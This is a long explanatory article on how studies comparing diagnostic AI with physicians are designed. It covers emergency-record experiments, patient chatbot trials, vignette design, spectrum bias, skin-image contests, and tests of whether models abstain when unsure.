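The patients came from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a large teaching hospital in Boston. The preprint, which covers a slightly larger group of 79, describes the method in more detail. The researchers drew the patients at random from a two-week period, but only from those admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. They copied the text of each record as it stood at three points. The first was triage, where a nurse decides how urgently a patient needs a doctor. At that point the record held little more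 than age, sex, main complaint, vital signs, and the nurse's note and presumptive diagnosis. The second point came after the emergency doctor had seen the patient, and the third when the patient reached the ward or intensive care.

Two senior hospital physicians, along with o1 and an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, read the same text and each listed possible diagnoses at every point. Two other physicians read each patient's full record, including later visits, and agreed on the final diagnosis. They then graded the lists from zero to five without knowing who wrote them. A list scored five if it contained the exact diagnosis and four if it contained something very close. Either score counted as a success.

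| | At triage | After the emergency doctor's assessment | On admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% (51 patients) | 72.4% (55) | 81.6% (62) |
| Physician 1 | 55.3% (42) | 61.8% (47) | 78.9% (60) |
| Physician 2 | 50.0% (38) | 52.6% (40) | 69.7% (53) |

At triage, o1 succeeded with nine more patients than one physician and 13 more than the other. By admission, its lead over the better physician had fallen to two patients. Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences at the first two points but not at admission, the third. The two physicians differed by seven patients at admission, so a different pair could have changed the result noticeably.

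At triage, o1 was at its weakest and missed a third of the diagnoses. Its lead over the physicians was widest there because they had even more trouble. The triage result is therefore consistent with the Mass General Brigham finding that models reason poorly early on.

To hide who had written each list, the researchers used software to extract the diagnoses, spell out abbreviations and put everything in the same format. The graders could guess whether a list came from a person or an AI, or say that they couldn't tell. One grader couldn't tell for 83.6% of the lists and guessed correctly for 15.2%. If both figures are shares of all the lists, about nine in ten of this grader's guesses were right, so the disguise worked well but not perfectly. The other grader hardly ever guessed.

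The experiment gave participants no good way to abstain. According to the preprint, one physician left two answers blank and o1 left one, and all three blanks scored zero. A doctor who left an answer blank because they needed to see the blood results before saying anything useful would have scored the same as one who was completely wrong.

### What the emergency records settle

The experiment does answer one important objection to vignettes. *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) quotes Adam Rodman, one of its senior researchers, as saying that the model's performance is "not just an artifact of the evaluation mechanisms like vignettes". His reading is fair, because nobody had rewritten these notes to make a good puzzle, and o1 still did at least as well as the two physicians.

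Rodman also said the result does not mean that simply deploying the model would improve care. An AI that reads a record relies on the people who produced it. By the second point, the text included the emergency doctor's examination, test results and thinking about the case. By the third, it included the admitting team's assessment and plan, which would often have named the likely disease. Both sides had this help, but because of it the 81.6% on admission partly measures how well o1 read other doctors' conclusions. Rodman added that a doctor in the room can look at patients, hear hesitation in their voices and phone other people for information.

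In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, points out that the two physicians were specialists in internal medicine, who treat patients after admission, so headlines about AI beating emergency doctors were wrong. NPR corrected its headline after the criticism. She adds that emergency doctors mainly want to know whether a patient has something that could kill them, rather than what the final diagnosis will be. If they can list only five possible causes of chest pain, they will include rare but deadly conditions and may leave out heartburn. If the patient has heartburn, the list is scored as a failure even though the doctor did the job properly. Panthagani suggests measuring how often the AI and the doctors each miss a deadly disease.

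Brodeur and colleagues make a similar point. They call their experiment a proof of concept because emergency department decisions are often about how urgent a case is, where the patient should go next and what to do immediately. Their sample also shows little about the decision to send someone home, because every patient in it was ill enough to be admitted and had a diagnosis on which the two graders agreed.

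Averages can also hide which patients an AI misdiagnoses. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield notes that the paper doesn't show which patients o1 got wrong. Its errors might be spread evenly, or they might fall mostly on elderly patients or people who don't speak English. A hospital that wanted the AI to defer on its weak cases would first need to know what they were.

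### Real patients rewritten as tidy cases

A study from Zhejiang University in China shows how closely an edited medical record can resemble a vignette. In *Performance evaluation of large language models*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared five models with 15 junior emergency doctors on 154 patients admitted through one hospital's emergency department in early 2025 with internal medical problems. The researchers excluded patients with incomplete records, as well as injured patients, because they couldn't obtain photographs of the injured patients' physical examinations. They rewrote the remaining records as structured text because some of the models handled images and disorganized notes poorly.

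Each doctor received about ten cases, with instructions to give the most likely diagnosis. Two senior emergency doctors graded the answers against the final diagnosis on the front sheet of the record. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 90.0% and the junior doctors 77.5%. ChatGPT-4o and Grok 3 also did significantly better than the doctors. When each disease group was analysed separately, the differences were significant only for respiratory disease, though some of the other groups were very small.

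These scores are shares of the available points. A correct diagnosis earned two points, and a partly correct diagnosis earned one. An answer counted as partly correct if it was nearly right and the difference would not have changed the treatment, or if it named several possibilities and one was right. The doctors gave many more partly correct answers than the models did. A doctor might write "respiratory tract infection" where a model wrote "acute suppurative tonsillitis", meaning infected tonsils with pus.

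The size of the AI's lead depends heavily on how partly correct answers are scored. DeepSeek-V3 was fully correct in 83.1% of cases and, judging by its scores, partly correct in about 14%. The doctors were fully correct in 61.5% and partly correct in 31.4%. DeepSeek-V3's lead is about 22 percentage points if partly correct answers get no marks and 12.5 points if they get half marks. With full marks, the lead would shrink to 4 points, with DeepSeek-V3 at about 97% and the doctors at about 93%.

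A vague answer can be a mild form of abstention. A doctor who writes "respiratory tract infection" may be declining to name the exact disease because the treatment would be the same. Or the doctor may not know the exact disease, and the patient may need a more precise answer. A grader who gives half marks for vague answers scores both situations the same.

The study also supports Li's complaint about long lists. In early trials, the researchers told the models to give no more than two main and five secondary diagnoses, and the models often added irrelevant diseases to reach the limit. The researchers warn that a list for an ordinary cold or throat infection could include lung cancer and lupus and still score well for completeness, because the scale had no penalty for irrelevant diagnoses. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the models' scores. They propose taking off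 one point for every 10% of a list that is irrelevant.

### Doctors behave differently in tests

A test doesn't feel like clinical work to doctors, even when the records are perfectly realistic. The Zhejiang doctors spent about six minutes on each case, with no patient waiting and nobody at risk if they were wrong. Doctors may take less care in these conditions, or they may concentrate harder because they know someone will grade them.

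*The "laboratory" effect* (Gur et al., 2008) compared how nine experienced radiologists read screening mammograms in the clinic and in the laboratory. Each radiologist first read a set of mammograms as part of their normal work, then read them again later in a laboratory session, mixed with others they had not read in the clinic. The laboratory sets contained more abnormal cases than everyday screening does. Because the images were the same, a change in performance had to come from the reader or the setting. On average, the radiologists performed better in the clinic and differed less from one another there.

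If this holds for other kinds of diagnosis, comparisons that test doctors away from their patients will tend to understate how well doctors diagnose. An AI given the same image should perform about the same in either place, so it would have an advantage in the test. Results from nine radiologists reading mammograms can't show how large the effect would be for a doctor reading emergency notes, or even whether it would go in the same direction. Researchers can at least check by comparing doctors' test answers with their decisions about similar patients at work.

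### Chatbots in the hands of the public

When patients use an AI at home, no clinician has collected the facts for it. Bean, Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how much this matters in a trial that *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026 and Science News described in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. They wrote scenarios about ten medical conditions and first gave them directly to GPT-4o, Command R+ and Llama 3. Then they randomly assigned almost 1,300 volunteers to work through a scenario either with one of the models or with another method of their choice, which for most people was a search engine.

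| | Identified the condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 95% | Over 56% |
| Volunteers using a model | Under 35% | About 44% |
| Volunteers using a search engine | Over 40% | Not reported |

Volunteers using the models did slightly worse than those using a search engine, and Mahdi says the difference is statistically meaningful. Comparing the models alone with people using a search engine would have made the models look more than twice as good. Much of the models' knowledge was lost in the conversation. People gave details a little at a time, left out important ones, and sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis.

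Small differences in wording could lead to dangerous advice. Two volunteers described the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, and both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o told them to get medical help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested that it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room. A good doctor would have asked how suddenly the pain began before offering any diagnosis, and GPT-4o could have done the same.

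The fall was about 12 percentage points for the choice of action, compared with 60 for the diagnosis. A person can correctly decide to see a doctor without knowing what is wrong, and for a patient at home this decision matters more than the diagnosis. A study that scored only the diagnosis would have exaggerated the practical harm, though a chatbot whose users choose the wrong action more than half the time is still a poor guide.

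The trial used models from late 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The volunteers had an advantage over real patients because they were given a written list of their symptoms in the scenario. Someone with a real headache would have to work out which of their aches and worries were relevant, probably while frightened or in pain.

### Vignettes in patients' own words

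Testing live patients is slow and can put them at risk, so researchers will go on using written cases. They can improve these cases by collecting them from the situations where people will use the AI. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* (Kopka, Napierala and colleagues, 2024) did this for apps and chatbots that advise people whether to seek care. Many earlier tests had used a set of 45 vignettes written by clinicians, with phrases few patients would use, such as "worsening dyspnea" for being short of breath. Some also included physical examination findings, which a patient at home wouldn't have.

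The RepVig method follows an idea from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who argued that researchers should sample test material directly from the setting they want to learn about. Kopka and colleagues started with 8,794 posts from two weeks in June 2023 on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people describe their symptoms and physicians reply. They set quotas for each type of symptom, such as five cases of muscle or bone pain and one of chest pain, based on what people usually enter into symptom apps. They then drew posts at random until they had 45. They corrected typing errors and converted units but otherwise left the text unchanged. Two physicians decided whether each person needed emergency care, ordinary medical care or only self-care.

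The researchers gave these cases to members of the public, symptom apps and language models, and compared the results with those for the clinicians' vignettes. All three groups were more accurate on the Reddit cases. Their odds of a correct answer were 1.5 to 2 times as high, so a group that got half of the clinicians' vignettes right would get 60% to 67% of the Reddit cases right. Their advice was also safer, but when they were wrong, they more often recommended too much care. The ranking of the best apps and language models also changed, so the testers' choice of vignettes could have affected which product someone picked.

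The task was easier with the Reddit patients' own words, whereas the Oxford volunteers' words made it much harder. One difference is that each Reddit case was a complete post, while the volunteers revealed their scenario piece by piece. The Reddit cases also covered a different mix of problems, so the wording may not be the main reason for the higher scores.

The method still removes some reasons to abstain. Kopka and colleagues left out posts with too little detail to judge, such as a single sentence about foot pain, and posts that made sense only with a picture. They wanted only posts from people who would consult a symptom app in that situation, and such apps don't accept pictures. But people do type a single sentence about foot pain into a chatbot, and the best response is to ask for more information. Researchers could keep the posts with too little detail and count a request for the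 missing details as correct.

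## Choosing the mix of patients

A study can use real patients with vague symptoms and still favour the AI or the clinicians, depending on which patients it includes. Some patients have advanced disease that almost any doctor would recognise, while others have an early or unusual form that looks harmless. Spectrum bias is the error that arises when the patients in a study differ in severity or type from those on whom doctors will use the test.

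The American physicians Ransohoff and Feinstein first described the problem in 1978. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) summarizes their observation that a study can misrepresent how a test performs in practice if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. The name "spectrum bias" comes from their discussion of the patient "spectrum".

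### How the mix can change who scores higher

Suppose an AI detects 95% of advanced cases of a disease and 70% of early ones, while clinicians detect 90% and 80%. The table shows the result for 1,000 people with the disease, using two mixes of advanced and early cases.

| Mix of cases | The AI detects | Clinicians detect |
|---|---|---|
| 800 advanced, 200 early | 760 + 140 = 900 (90%) | 720 + 160 = 880 (88%) |
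| 300 advanced, 700 early | 285 + 490 = 775 (77.5%) | 270 + 560 = 830 (83%) |

The AI leads the clinicians by 2 percentage points when most cases are advanced and trails them by 5.5 when most are early, although neither has become better or worse at diagnosing either kind of case. They would tie if two-thirds of the cases were advanced.

The set of mostly advanced cases might come from a specialist hospital clinic and the set of mostly early cases from a screening programme. Each result is right for its own setting, but a health service that used the hospital result to choose an AI for screening would pick the weaker reader. Researchers can prevent this mistake by reporting sensitivity separately for early and advanced disease, so that others can redo the calculation for their own mix of patients. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that describing the severity of participants' disease is already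 part of STARD, a set of guidelines for reporting diagnostic studies.

The ranking reverses in this example because the AI and the clinicians are each better at detecting a different stage. An AI that detected more of both early and advanced cases would have the higher sensitivity with any mix, though the size of its lead would vary. Readers can't tell from a single overall sensitivity which of these situations applies.

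### Prevalence and severity

The share of cases that are advanced is different from prevalence. In the earlier chest pain example, changing the prevalence altered the predictive values but not sensitivity or specificity. That calculation assumed that heart attacks were equally easy to spot at every prevalence.

Even on that assumption, prevalence can change whether the AI or the clinicians have the higher overall accuracy if one is better at detecting disease and the other at ruling it out in healthy people. Suppose an AI has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and clinicians have 95% and 85%. If 10% of patients have the disease, the AI correctly classifies 93.5% of patients and the clinicians 86%. If half of the patients have it, the AI correctly classifies 87.5% and the clinicians 90%.

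A test's sensitivity can change with the severity of disease in the patients studied. One common definition of diabetes is a fasting glucose level of at least 7.0 millimoles per litre. A slightly inaccurate test could easily miss someone whose true level is 7.1, but it would hardly ever miss someone at 15. Sensitivity will therefore be lower in a study with many people just above the cutoff than in a study of people far above it. Specificity also depends on the people without the disease, and it falls if many of them are just below the cutoff or have another illness that looks much the same.

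Prevalence and severity often change together, because a hospital clinic tends to see both more disease and more advanced disease than a family doctor does. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the invented example of a family doctor considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with cold symptoms. In one report, which compared 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from the orthopaedic clinic, the test's sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. In another report, on the general population, they were 72% and 92%. About 10% of this doctor's patients have a bacterial infection. A positive result would mean a 78% chance of infection according to the hospital figures but only 50% according to the population figures, and that difference might well change the decision to prescribe an antibiotic.

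The effect is often smaller in real studies. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results), about a third of which found that sensitivity or specificity changed with prevalence. In the pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each point that prevalence rose, so a rise from 10% to 30% could lower it by 2 to 10 points. Many gaps between AI and clinicians are no larger than that, which is a good reason not to compare an AI's score from one study with clinicians' scores from another.

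### How much study design has inflated accuracy

The easiest way to run a diagnostic study is to collect people who definitely have the disease, add a group who definitely don't, and see whether the test can tell them apart. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes this as comparing "the sickest of the sick" with the "healthiest of the healthy". This design overstates sensitivity because few of the cases are early, and it overstates specificity because few of the healthy people have anything that resembles the disease. The article warns that studies of AI can have the same flaw.

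Lijmer and colleagues (1999) measured how much this matters. They examined 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests from 184 studies, and compared those with various design flaws to those without. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number. It is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has odds of 9 to 1 in people with the disease and 1 to 9 in people without it, so its diagnostic odds ratio is 81.

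Studies with separate groups of diseased and healthy people reported diagnostic odds ratios three times as high as those in studies of ordinary clinical patients, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 4.5 times. The difference in sensitivity and specificity is smaller. A test with 90% sensitivity and specificity in a study with separate groups has an odds ratio of 81. Dividing that by three gives 27, so in a clinic its sensitivity and specificity might each be about 84%. That is still a large difference for patients, because the test would miss 16% of people with the disease instead of 10%.

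Later evidence is less clear about the size of the effect. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006) covered 487 studies and found the most inflated results, by a factor of 4.9, in those that compared severe cases with healthy people. However, the plausible range was 0.6 to 37.3, which includes no inflation. The estimate was more precise for studies that had not enrolled patients consecutively (one after another as they arrived). Their odds ratios were 1.5 times as high, with a range of 1.0 to 2.1.

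The mix of patients may hardly affect some tests. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled studies of a test that detects the genetic material of tuberculosis bacteria. When the researchers left out four studies that had used people with no suspected tuberculosis as controls, the overall accuracy changed little. Only five studies remained, so this analysis could have missed a moderate effect. The mix of patients also probably affects a test for a specific germ less than it affects a judgement about how something looks, which is what most diagnostic AI for images makes.

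These reviews looked at one test at a time, so they don't show whether an easy mix helps AI more than it helps clinicians. An easy mix probably makes both look better than they are. It may also hide differences between them, because two readers who both recognise nearly every obvious case will get nearly the same score.

### How the mix sets the abstention rate

The mix of patients also affects how often an AI abstains. Suppose developers choose a confidence threshold at which their model abstains on 5% of clear-cut cases and 50% of borderline ones. In a study with 900 clear-cut cases and 100 borderline ones, the model abstains on 95. In a clinic with 400 clear-cut cases and 600 borderline ones, it abstains on 320. A hospital that had set aside specialist time for 95 cases would have more than three times as many to review. If the researchers had also excluded the cases the model abstained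 on from their accuracy figures, those figures would cover an even easier mix of patients.

The share of patients the chest pain pathway left under observation was also more than twice as high in one study as in another, although the hospitals may have used the pathway differently.

*Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2024) tested a Google model that identifies skin conditions from photographs on cases from Stanford Health Care's online consultation system. The model had been trained on 41,290 cases from elsewhere, in which acne, eczema and psoriasis were common. The Stanford cases included more skin infections, such as ringworm and shingles. The cases on which the model was confident had a mix of conditions similar to its training data, while the low-confidence cases included more of the conditions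 that were rare in that data. A clinic that sees many of those conditions should therefore expect more abstentions than the developers did.

The mix affected accuracy too. When Rikhye and colleagues resampled the Stanford cases to match the mix in the model's development data, accuracy rose by 10.0 percentage points on photographs taken by clinicians and 8.4 points on those taken by patients. They found no association between the model's errors and patients' age, sex or skin type. Abstaining would have been the right response to the 12 cases the study left out because a panel of dermatologists could not diagnose them, for reasons such as a poor image or very little visible disease.

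A hospital can guard against an unexpected abstention rate by trying the threshold on a sample of its own patients before using the AI. Rikhye and colleagues similarly set aside 20% of the Stanford cases to readjust the model's confidence scores for the new mix.

### Diseases the model has never seen

A disease absent from the training data is a harder problem than one that was rare in it. A typical image classifier divides 100% of its confidence among the conditions it was trained on. If it was trained on eight conditions and the patient has a ninth, every answer it can give is wrong. Mehta and colleagues (2022) point out that skin models may assign a condition absent from their training data to a category they were trained on with high confidence, so low confidence is not a reliable warning.

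The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which organizes public contests for skin-image AI, tested this in 2019. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest and a comparison with dermatologists. The organizers gave teams 25,331 training images of eight conditions, including melanoma, ordinary moles and basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that rarely spreads. All the images were dermoscopic, meaning they were taken through a magnifying lens that removes surface glare.

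The test set had 8,238 images, some of which showed scars, eczema, psoriasis, infections or other conditions outside the eight. The correct answer for these was a ninth category, "not trained". They made up 2,047 images, a quarter of the test set, according to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* (Ma, Han and Liu, 2026). A model that never gave the ninth answer could therefore be right on at most 75% of the images, however well it recognised the eight conditions.

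Sixty-four teams submitted 129 algorithms that used only the images. The organizers ranked them by balanced accuracy, the average of an algorithm's scores on each category. The best algorithm reached 82.0% on images from Vienna, which came from the same collection as an earlier contest. It reached only 58.8% on images from Barcelona, which the organizers had collected to be closer to everyday practice. Unknown conditions caused only part of this drop. The median algorithm scored 68% on the Vienna images and 49% on the Barcelona images of the eight known conditions. Including the unknown conditions lowered its Barcelona score to 42%.

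Eighteen dermatologists also classified images from a pool of 1,269 in the test set, choosing among the same nine answers. The table shows the share that the AI and the dermatologists each got right in five of the nine categories.

| Correct answer | Dermatologists | All algorithms | Top three algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 62% | 58% | 70% |
| Mole | 56% | 76% | 76% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 70% | 80% | 91% |
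| Squamous cell carcinoma (another skin cancer) | 65% | 31% | 62% |
| Not trained | 26% | 6% | 1% |

The top three algorithms did better than the average dermatologist on most known conditions, but almost never recognised an unknown one. The scoring may have encouraged this. Unknown conditions made up a quarter of the test images but were only one of the nine categories averaged for the score, so a team could win the contest while failing on nearly all of them. The winning team trained its model on extra images of healthy skin, warts and cysts to help it recognise unknown conditions, but it still identified only 1.6% of them.

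The algorithms still led overall despite these failures. In batches of 30 images, the best algorithms averaged about 19 correct answers and the dermatologists 15.7. If each batch included five unknown conditions, as the organizers intended, the algorithms got about 76% of the known conditions right and the dermatologists about 58%. With those scores, the dermatologists would lead only if unknown conditions made up more than roughly 40% of the images. A comparison limited to the eight known conditions would have made the algorithms' lead look larger and hidden their worst mistakes.

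Those mistakes could have harmed patients. The 25 best algorithms labelled 47.1% of the unknown conditions as cancer, usually basal cell carcinoma, probably because scars and inflamed skin are pink like that cancer. Most of the unknown conditions were benign. If doctors had relied on these algorithms to decide whom to biopsy, nearly half of the patients with such conditions might have had the procedure needlessly and worried about cancer.

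The "not trained" answer was an unusual kind of abstention, and the dermatologists' 26% probably understates their skill. A dermatologist who recognised psoriasis could not write "psoriasis" and had to know that the disease was outside the eight categories. A dermatologist who could not decide between a mole and a melanoma had no suitable answer, because "not trained" would have been wrong in either case.

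The 2019 algorithms are old, but some newer models still rely on a simple rule for unknown conditions. The model that Ma and colleagues describe is trained on the same eight conditions and answers "unknown" when its confidence is below 60%, so it would still mislabel an unfamiliar disease if its confidence were higher.

### Rare and difficult lesions in a newer test

In a much larger comparison, published in *JAMA Dermatology* in June 2026 as *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*, Anriot, Yan and colleagues compared three AI models with 652 physicians on a collection of 1,117 cases. Each physician's test included 100 of these cases, and some physicians took it more than once. One model was an older type of image classifier. The other two were versions of PanDerm, a newer model trained on about two million images. One version used only the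 dermoscopic image, while the other also used ordinary photographs and details about the patient. The main measure was how often the models and physicians chose the correct diagnostic category out of nine.

| Physicians or model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Physicians with less than 1 year of experience | 59.1% |
| Physicians with 1 to 3 years | 68.2% |
| Physicians with more than 10 years | 74.2% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
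| Older image classifier | 56.7% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with photographs and patient details | 66.3% |

The study's abstract labels the 68.2% group "less than 3 years", but this group can't include the beginners, because it scored higher than the average for all physicians. Physicians with three to ten years of experience did about as well as the image-only version of PanDerm. Whether the AI "beat doctors" therefore depends on which doctors and which model are compared. PanDerm led the average physician by 6.3 points and trailed the most experienced by 2 points.

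The results also depended on the measure. When lesions only had to be classified as benign or malignant, the image-only version of PanDerm had a balanced accuracy of 82%, compared with 65% for the physicians. It correctly identified 94% of benign lesions and the physicians identified 65%, according to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*. With only two categories, balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so these figures imply that PanDerm missed about 30% of the cancers.

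The same arithmetic gives a sensitivity of about 65% for the physicians as a whole. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation in McNulty (2026), *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, that physicians accepted more false alarms to avoid missing cancers. The explanation does seem to fit the most experienced group, who had the highest sensitivity of all. When an AI has better specificity and experts have better sensitivity, the prevalence of cancer can determine which has the higher overall accuracy. In a clinic where nearly every lesion is benign, PanDerm would have the higher overall accuracy, even if the experts caught more of the cancers.

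The cases came from the Test of Dermoscopy for International Validation (TODIV), an online test that lets clinicians check their own skills. Its images come from real patients' records (Anriot, Durand and colleagues, 2026, *Taking an Online Dermoscopy Test Improves the Practice*). Luc Thomas, the senior researcher on both papers, says in HMP Global Learning Network's *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that earlier contests were "kind of unfair to human beings". His team's test included melanomas and moles, but also other cancers, benign growths that resemble them, and very rare tumours such as Merkel cell carcinoma.

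The researchers deliberately included uncommon and difficult lesions, which makes the range of conditions more realistic, but the test probably has a higher proportion of them than an ordinary clinic would see. Microsoft's study of published hospital puzzles had a similar but more extreme problem. A lead of 2 points is small enough for the proportions to matter. Suppose the most experienced physicians were 10 points ahead of PanDerm on rare and atypical lesions but 1 point behind on common ones. If 30% of the lesions were rare or atypical, the physicians would lead by 2.3 points overall. If only 5% were, PanDerm would lead by about half a point. These numbers are invented, but a clinic could do the real calculation if results were reported separately for common and rare lesions.

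PanDerm also had some trouble with unfamiliar material. Anriot and colleagues were surprised that the version with photographs and patient details did worse than the image-only version. Their likely explanation, quoted by McNulty, is that the model had trained on close-up photographs while the test used more distant and complex ones. Many of the cancers that both versions missed seemed to be on the hands or feet. Anriot and colleagues suspect that public training collections contain too few melanomas from these areas. Such melanomas make up a larger share of cases in people with darker skin, who were underrepresented in the study, so the model might miss a higher proportion of melanomas in a more diverse population.

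Neither the study's abstract nor The ASCO Post's account mentions a way for the physicians or the models to decline a case, so both sides' scores probably include guesses about lesions that a dermatologist would normally remove and send to a laboratory.

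## Letting the model decline to answer

Researchers can let a doctor or an AI decline a case by including an option such as "I don't know", or by measuring confidence and setting aside the least confident answers. But a change of wording can halve the number of cases a model declines, and a model's confidence may not match how often it is right. Most of the experiments tested only models, so they can't show whether doctors would do better.

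### Why researchers force an answer

When the AI and the clinicians must answer every case in the same set, neither can raise its score by skipping the hard patients. This rule also keeps differences in caution from affecting how many cases are answered. Two doctors with equal knowledge may differ in how sure they want to be before they commit to a diagnosis, and the more cautious one would leave more cases blank if the study allowed it. A doctor who is only 60% sure still knows something useful, which would go unrecorded if the doctor left the case blank.

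Asking for a ranked differential diagnosis instead of a single answer also leaves some room for doubt.

### What a forced answer hides

A lucky guess gets the same mark as a well-founded diagnosis, so the study doesn't test whether the doctor or the AI can tell the two apart. This matters in a clinic because a doctor who knows they are guessing can order a test or ask a colleague. The invented example below has 100 patients, each diagnosed by both a doctor and an AI.

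| | Doctor | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sure of the diagnosis | 65 patients, 62 right | 95 patients, 71 right |
| Unsure | 35 patients, 8 right | 5 patients, 3 right |
| Score with forced answers | 70 | 74 |
| Score if a specialist takes the unsure cases and gets 80% right | 62 + 28 = 90 | 71 + 4 = 75 |

The AI scores 4 points higher than the doctor when both must answer every case, but 15 points lower when both can decline cases they are unsure about. The AI is slightly more knowledgeable, but it gives confident wrong answers for 24 patients, compared with three for the doctor. If their results were swapped, requiring an answer to every case would hide the strengths of a cautious AI.

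A ranked list of diagnoses doesn't show how sure the doctor is. A doctor could write "heart attack, lung clot, muscle strain" when 95% sure of a heart attack or only 40% sure. Some scoring methods also reward a list simply for being long.

Adding a "don't know" option doesn't solve the problem either if a blank scores the same as a wrong answer, as it did in the experiment with 76 emergency patients. On a question with four choices, a blind guess earns a quarter of a mark on average and a blank earns nothing, so anyone who wants a high score should always guess.

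Researchers could get most of the benefits of both designs by asking two questions. Everyone would have to answer the first, "What is your best diagnosis?" The second, "What would you do now?", would offer choices such as treating the patient, ordering a test or referring. Everett and colleagues came close to this when they gave doctors points for their proposed next steps as well as for the diagnosis.

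### Five ways to ask for a diagnosis

| Answer format | What the doctor or AI has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Pick the right diagnosis from a list | The answer is in view, and guessing sometimes works |
| Open diagnosis | Name the disease without a list | Someone has to judge whether the wording matches the reference diagnosis |
| "None of the above" | Reject every diagnosis on the list | It can be a confident answer instead of an admission of doubt |
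| "I don't know" | Admit doubt | Use of the option may depend on its wording |
| Request for more information | Recognise that something is missing and ask for it | Graders have to decide when asking was necessary |

The first two formats already give very different results. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 1,035 written cases with and without answer options. They presented each case in pieces over several turns and asked for a diagnosis at the end. The models averaged 76.9% accuracy with options and 57.0% without. Every model did worse without options on all five sets of cases. The largest average fall, from 79.7% to 44.3%, was on skin cases from public teaching materials.

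Most of the seven models were small. The best known, GPT-5-mini, is a smaller version of GPT-5, and Fang and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning. On 99 cases written by dermatologists, it scored 100% with options and 84.8% without them.

Random guessing explains only part of the gap. If every question had four options, and a model guessed at random whenever it could not produce the answer itself, it would need to produce about 69% of the answers to score 76.9%. Guessing would then account for about 8 of the 20 points. Much of the rest probably comes from having the options listed, since recognising a disease is easier than naming it unprompted, and a model can sometimes rule out the wrong options.

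The scoring may also have contributed. GPT-5-mini graded the open answers that software couldn't match automatically, and an answer that matched none of the original options counted as wrong even if it was clinically reasonable. But GPT-5-mini also accepted some wrong matches. Two physicians reviewed a sample of 70 graded answers and confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it had accepted.

A 20-point difference is larger than o1's lead over either physician at triage in the emergency experiment. If researchers gave one side a list of options and the other a blank line, the format alone could determine which scored higher. Giving both sides the same format is fairer, but a list may still help one more than the other. Fang and colleagues tested no doctors.

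### When the right answer is missing

A patient in a clinic may have a disease that nobody has suggested yet. Researchers imitate this by deleting the right answer from a multiple-choice question and adding a way to reject the remaining answers.

Guo and colleagues did this with 17 models on three sets of medical questions. Two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 Chat, and the other fifteen were open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), most of them small by current standards. The hardest questions came from Clinical Challenges in the *JAMA* journals, which describe a real patient and ask what to do next. When these questions offered three wrong answers and "None of the above", GPT-4o correctly chose "None of the above" about 30% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 50%, compared with 25% for random guessing. All 17 models were worse at rejecting a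 list of wrong answers than at finding the right answer when it was there, and within several model families the gap was wider in the larger models.

The wording of the abstention option also mattered. GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" 50% of the time, but when Guo and colleagues replaced it with "I don't know" or "I need assistance", the rate fell to 25% and 20%, respectively. The wrong options stayed the same, so wording alone could change the abstention rate a study reports.

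Newer and larger models also had trouble when the right answer was missing. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested five models on 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, half of them with the right answer removed. The models could choose an option or abstain. The table shows how often they chose a wrong option when the right one had been removed, first with ordinary instructions and then when warned to abstain unless highly confident.

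| Model | Ordinary instructions | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% |

The warning helped every model. Grok 3 improved most, but it also became less accurate on the questions that still had a right answer. The other four models lost an average of only about one percentage point of accuracy across these questions and a similar African set. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were recent when Handler and colleagues tested them.

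In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) hid the question from the models. The models still rarely chose "I abstain", even though the instructions described abstaining as a safety decision with consequences for patients.

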